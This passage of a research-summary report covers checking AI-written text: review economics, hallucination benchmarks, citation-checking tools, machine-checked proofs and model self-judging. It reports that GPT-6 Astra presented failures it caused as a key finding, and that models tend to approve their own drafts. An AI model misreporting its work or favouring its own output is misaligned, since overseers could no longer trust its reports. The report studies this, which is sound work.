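Under these assumptions, there is a threshold level of technology beyond which further progress never increases reviewing time or verified knowledge, and may reduce both. They can level off if the editor stops distinguishing between researchers. Achim needs a further condition for the decline to continue indefinitely, roughly that it takes less reviewer time to handle the better researchers' work as broad papers with lighter review. The theorem does not locate the threshold, so it cannot show whether science has passed it. Below the threshold, making papers easier to write may help.

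Two of the model's assumptions seem doubtful for real journals. Editors can see the abstract and the author's earlier work as well as the paper's scope, so they should lose less information than the editor in the model. AI may also save reviewers time. The finding by Kusumegi and colleagues supports the idea that a signal has weakened. The evidence that reviewers withdraw for the reason Achim gives is weaker, because they were declining more invitations long before AI made writing easier. However, Achim does cite a survey in which a paper's expected contribution to its field was among the main reasons for agreeing to review.

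Even past the threshold, society as a whole might gain, because in the model the effort researchers save on writing can outweigh the loss of verified knowledge.

### Fees, quotas and better screening

A fee can replace the deterrent that effort used to provide. In the example above, the weak researcher now gains $400 from submitting the long paper, a $600 benefit minus $200 of work. A strong researcher who values the thorough review at $1,000, and also needs $200 of work for the extra pages, would gain $800. An extra fee of between $400 and $800 for long papers would therefore deter the weak researcher but not the strong one. A flat fee would not separate them, because it adds the same amount to long and short papers. Real fees are mostly flat. According to figures that Achim cites, 22.6 per cent of 500 economics journals charge a fee, with a median of $143.

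The example assumes that everyone can afford to pay what a review is worth to them. A gifted student with $300 to spare could not pay a $400 fee, while a well-funded laboratory could pay it for mediocre work. The fee would partly select for wealth, which honest newcomers have the least of. Waivers would help, but someone would have to decide who deserves one.

Court penalties work like a fee that people pay only if they are caught. Among US lawyer entries with a dollar figure in Charlotin's database, Vaquill found a median penalty of $3,000. If one in 20 briefs with an invented case led to such a penalty (the share is a guess), the expected cost would be $150 per brief. That is less than many lawyers charge for an hour, so the threat to their reputation is probably the stronger reason to check. An advantage of penalties is that they cost honest newcomers nothing.

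Naito argues that quotas are a better remedy than more reviewers because they act on volume directly. He compares the load (the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one needs) with the reviewing time available. If the load grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth multiplies the time left before the overload, and a cap that stops growth prevents it.

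A partial slowdown helps less when overload is close. Suppose a journal has 20 per cent more reviewing time than it needs. If submissions grow by 30 per cent a year, it will run out of spare time in about eight months. Halving the growth rate would extend that to 16 months, whereas doubling the number of reviewers would extend it to 40. Naito's argument is strongest for institutions that act early or can stop growth completely. In Naito's simulations, which rely on assumed figures, limiting the flow added a median of three years, but most runs lost this gain if the effect wore off within about six years.

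A cap on the number of papers also ignores their length. Naito gives the example of a patent application with three claims and ten pages, which takes far less time to examine than one with 50 claims and 120 pages. Naito proposes scoring submissions by such countable features and limiting the total score that an institution accepts, with a waiting period for people who want to exceed the limit. This would stop authors from merging two papers to avoid a cap, but it could also discourage them from including the detail readers need to check their work.

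A quota of two papers a month does not affect most newcomers, since few have a third paper to submit. It might affect a student who uploads papers for a whole research group. Delays are a more serious problem. A professor can wait a few months for a paper to appear, but someone applying for a first job may not be able to.

Of these remedies, only better screening restores the information about quality that the editor has lost. Achim proves that having more of this information before review can never reduce verified knowledge, provided that authors cannot manipulate it. An author's record is the easiest information to use, because nobody can quickly fake ten years of sound work. But newcomers have no record, so an editor who relied on it would use reviewers' time well on average but overlook good work by unknown people. Evidence about the work itself, such as data and code that others can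 run, would be fairer, though some of it takes a lot of time or money to produce and AI may make it easier to fake.

Achim also considers letting researchers pay reviewers for their time. This works well in an ideal market, because everyone pays for the checking they cause. In a real market, nobody could measure how carefully a reviewer worked, only how long, and reviewers paid per report would have a reason to write reports quickly.

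The model also supports using tools that speed up checking, such as software that tests calculations, code or formal proofs while experts judge novelty and importance. Naito objects that a person accountable for a decision would have to verify the software's verdict as well. This objection is strongest when the software only gives an opinion. If a program reports that it could not find a cited case, the reader can check that one case, which takes much less time than looking up every citation in the brief.

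## Tests of search and automated checking

Software that flags doubtful citations works on a finished text. Search could help earlier, by giving the model the right source before it writes. How much either helps depends on which errors remain after it is used.

### What search adds to the prompt

When an assistant searches the web, the model writes a query, a search engine returns links with short extracts, and the program copies text from some of the pages into the prompt. The model then generates its answer by predicting the next token, as it does without search. If a page gives a date, the model becomes much more likely to write that date, but it can still make claims that no page supports.

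When someone asks a model whether a small town's library opens on Sundays, the search may find the library of another town with the same name. It may find the right page, which lists hours only for Monday to Saturday, and the model may add Sunday hours anyway. Or it may find a business directory with outdated hours, which the model repeats accurately. A reader who opens the link can catch the first two errors, but probably not the third.

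Search works very well for short questions with one well-documented answer. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites an accuracy of 95.1 per cent on SimpleQA for a version of GPT-5 that reasons and searches the web. About 3 per cent of SimpleQA's questions probably contain errors, which leaves little room to improve.

### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues therefore built a harder test, with 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. For the first three subjects, the researchers sampled up to five claims from each answer and checked whether the cited work exists and matches the details given, and whether it fully supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In programming, a whole answer fails if its code installs, imports or calls something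 that does not exist.

The table gives the hallucination rates for the two models that they tested both with and without search. GPT-5.2 had reasoning switched on.

| | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
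| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Opus's average and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. The two increases, for GPT-5.2 in law and Opus in programming, are small enough to be due to chance.

For research papers, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference itself was wrong. Subtracting that from the overall rate leaves the rate of claims whose reference is real and has correct details but does not support them.

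| | Reference wrong | Reference right, claim unsupported | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2, search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search removed most of the wrong references, as one would expect if models invent titles because they lack the memory to store the real ones. But it hardly changed how often GPT-5.2 attached an unsupported claim to a correct reference. Such claims made up 63 per cent of its errors without search and 88 per cent with it. Most of the remaining errors are therefore the kind that takes longest to check, because looking up the title does not expose them. For example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that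 do not change over time.

One cause is that the models could not open PDFs from their search results, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. Opus cited more encyclopaedic sources, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. Opus may have done better partly because it chose sources that are easier to read, rather than because it read more carefully.

These rates are much higher than a typical user would see. Half of the research questions came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations, both models date from late 2025, and a claim fails if its source supports only part of it. An unsupported claim can still be true. The comparison between search and no search is more informative than the rates.

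Between 4 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references in the first answer about research papers, depending on the model, also reappeared in later answers, so a follow-up question in the same conversation is a poor way to check an answer. In a separate test with short questions, models declined to answer more often when asked about invented artworks and papers than about real but little-known ones, which supports the suspicion that half-known subjects are riskier than unknown ones.

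### Bibliographies written with search

A bibliography should be an easier task for a model with search, because each detail has a correct value in some database. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and first authors of 931 real papers. They asked for each paper's BibTeX entry, a structured record that typesetting software turns into a reference. The models could search the web and did so for 97.4 per cent of the entries. The researchers checked up to nine fields per entry, such as author, year, pages and DOI, against scholarly databases.

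The models got 83.6 per cent of the fields right, but only 50.9 per cent of the entries were entirely correct. Most of the faulty fields were blank. Blank fields made up 10.1 per cent of all fields, while 1.8 per cent were invented and 1.0 per cent came from another paper or the wrong version. The models rarely described the wrong paper altogether. Only 14 of the 1,372 entries with an error had three or more fields from another source.

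Accuracy was 92.7 per cent for highly cited papers, 82.0 per cent for little-cited ones and 65.0 per cent for papers from 2025 and 2026. For page numbers alone, it fell from 93.2 per cent for highly cited papers to 41.4 per cent for recent ones. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models often find the right paper but reconstruct its details from memory. This is plausible, but they could not see whether a detail came from a web page or from memory. Poor search results must also contribute to the errors, because GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7 per cent for 2025 to 34.6 per cent for 2026, although its training data ends before either year.

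Their remedy is clibib, a small program that fetches the publisher's deposited record without a language model. They tested it in two ways. In the single-stage version, the model searched the web, called clibib itself and then wrote the entry. This raised the accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude from 80.9 to 85.3 per cent, but introduced errors into 4.8 per cent of the fields the models had previously got right. In the two-stage version, the model wrote its entry first. A program then fetched the record, checked that the titles roughly matched and had the model replace its own details with the publisher's. Accuracy for all three models rose to 91.5 per cent, 78.3 per cent of entries were fully correct, and only 0.8 per cent of previously correct fields became wrong.

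Some of the two-stage version's advantage may come from how the test was set up. According to the published algorithm, its lookup starts from the web address or DOI in the benchmark's own record of the paper, whereas the single-stage model had to find one. An author with a half-remembered title would not have that address or DOI. The researchers also built their answer key partly from the same service that clibib uses, though the gains were no smaller in the fields where they could compare the key with other databases.

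### Splitting a text into claims

Checking whether a source supports a sentence takes more steps. The automatic judge in HalluHard handles the claim about SimpleQA, for example, as follows.

1. A language model extracts each claim that comes with a citation, here that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge.
2. The model writes a search query and receives five results. The program opens up to two web pages and one PDF. If the evidence is insufficient, the model tries another query, up to five times in all.
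3. The program divides the text it has found into blocks and keeps those closest in meaning to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
4. The model decides whether the reference is correct and whether the text supports the claim. If it cannot decide, another model with web access takes over.

Any step can introduce an error. The first may miss a claim, which then goes unchecked, and the third may discard a sentence that qualifies a finding. Like any claim-by-claim check, the procedure also can't detect what a text leaves out. But it improves on an earlier checker, SAFE, which used only the short extracts in search results and could miss evidence in a table or footnote.

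To test the judge, two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. The judge agreed with their joint verdict on 97.0 per cent of references and 87.9 per cent of decisions about support. SAFE's figures were 94.0 and 81.8 per cent. The students agreed with each other on 92.5 per cent of decisions about support, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes are cases where careful people disagree.

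The students needed around ten hours, or about five minutes per claim, because they had to understand the papers first. The judge's web searches for ten answers cost about 11 cents, plus the cost of running the model. This is a large saving, but checking still took the machine more work than writing, because ten answers turned into some 120 claims, each with up to five rounds of searching. At 87.9 per cent agreement, a careful person would dispute about 12 of every 100 verdicts from the judge, and nothing marks which ones.

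### Tools that detect invented references

Checking whether a reference exists is simpler, and several free tools are designed to do it. In July 2026, Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems with 33, including wrong titles, authors and DOIs, and works they could not trace.

| | Problems caught (of 33) | Problems missed | Good references flagged (of 71) | Share of alarms that were right |
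|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 1 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 2 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 4 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 9 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 15 | 20 | 47% |

RefChecker missed almost nothing, but it flagged half of the good references. HalRef flagged good references about as often as bad ones, so its flags did not help separate the two on these documents. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed nearly half of the problems. It searches only three databases, all centred on computing and related sciences, so it would probably struggle with other subjects.

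The tools raise false alarms when they misread a reference in a PDF or when their databases lack the work. A publisher's own record can also be wrong, as the audit of computing education found. Three documents are too few to rank the tools reliably, and 26 of the 33 problems came from a single document.

The documents also contained far more bad references than most papers do. Suppose an editor runs 100,000 references through an automated checker, and 0.3 per cent of them are invented, roughly the rate Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv and PubMed Central. Suppose the checker catches 95 per cent of the invented references and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the real ones, a far lower false-alarm rate than any of the five tools achieved.

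| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| Real | 997 | 98,703 | 99,700 |
| Total | 1,282 | 98,718 | 100,000 |

Only 285 of the 1,282 alarms, or 22 per cent, are correct. If a third of the references were invented, 98 per cent of the same checker's alarms would be correct. If RefChecker's results carried over to ordinary papers, only about one alarm in 175 would be correct.

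Even if only 22 per cent of its alarms are correct, the hypothetical checker is very useful to someone who follows them up. Checking every alarm takes 107 hours at five minutes each, compared with more than 8,300 hours to look up every reference. But a paper with 50 real references has a 39 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, so a journal that automatically rejected flagged papers would turn away about two in five such papers. The consequences for authors can be serious. Badalova and Mayr cite a Nature report that researchers who use hallucinated references face a ban from arXiv, and they recommend these tools only for preliminary screening.

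### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics and software, checking can be much easier than writing. A formal proof is a series of steps in an exact language, and a proof checker is a small program that accepts the proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model hallucinates while writing such a proof, because the checker rejects any invalid version and the model has to try again.

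Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are software that other programs reuse. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing cannot rule out crashes, because nobody can try every input.

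The researchers therefore turned the existing tests into exact statements, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude had to prove that the program would not fail on any input of up to 64 megabytes. Attempting the proof could expose faults in a program, and Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

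Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Claude's proofs run to 180 million lines. At one line a second, a person would need 50,000 hours to read them. Hardly anyone will read them, but people can rely on them because an automated checker has tested every step.

A person still has to read the statement that Claude proved, which is narrower than "this library is safe". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees cover 239 entry points (places where a test feeds data into a library) and assume a simplified model of one type of chip and the Linux operating system. A library that displayed the wrong picture without crashing could still pass.

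In mathematics, the statement to be proved can be very short. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a computer-checked proof in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, but the theorem fits in one sentence: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2.

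### Why most prose has no such check

A proof checker cannot test a sentence such as "lower speed limits cut child road injuries by 40 per cent". Somebody would first have to specify which roads, which injuries and what comparison it means, and each choice could change whether it is true. Even then, a proof could show only that the conclusion follows from the data and the assumptions, not that the police had recorded the injuries correctly.

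A program can easily check some parts of a text, for example by redoing a sum, running code or confirming that a quotation appears word for word in its source. Writers can quote the supporting passage beside each claim, so that a program checks the words and the reader only has to judge what they mean. But the quotation may leave out an important qualification in the next sentence of the source.

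### Models that judge their own work

For the rest of a text, the available automatic check is usually a language model's judgment. But models can favour their own work when they judge it, a tendency known as self-preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse. A model with self-preference would tend to approve its own drafts when they still need correction. If developers used its judgments in training, they could also reward the faults it misses.

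The newest models still produce drafts that need correction. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a group that studies progress in AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. In an earlier round of the same research, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The calculation was fine but the interpretation was wrong. A model might overlook such a fault in its own work, because a reviewer that interpreted the results in the same way would have passed the report.

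Adding a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a draft contains 100 false claims and a reviewer misses 20 of them. If a second reviewer also misses a fifth of the claims, but its misses are unrelated to the first's, about four errors would remain. A second reviewer with the same gaps in its knowledge would leave all 20. Two models from different companies may share gaps, as in the orthodontics study, because they learn from much of the same text.

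Self-preference should bias a model less when it checks a claim against a passage than when it picks the better of two reports. HalluHard's judge ran on an OpenAI model, yet with search switched on it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a worse score than Claude. This does not rule out bias, because another judge might have scored GPT-5.2 even worse. Rao and Callison-Burch relied less on a model's judgement, using simple matching rules to settle 93.6 per cent of the bibliography fields and a model only for the rest. A person who rechecked a sample of the model's verdicts agreed with 80 per cent of them.
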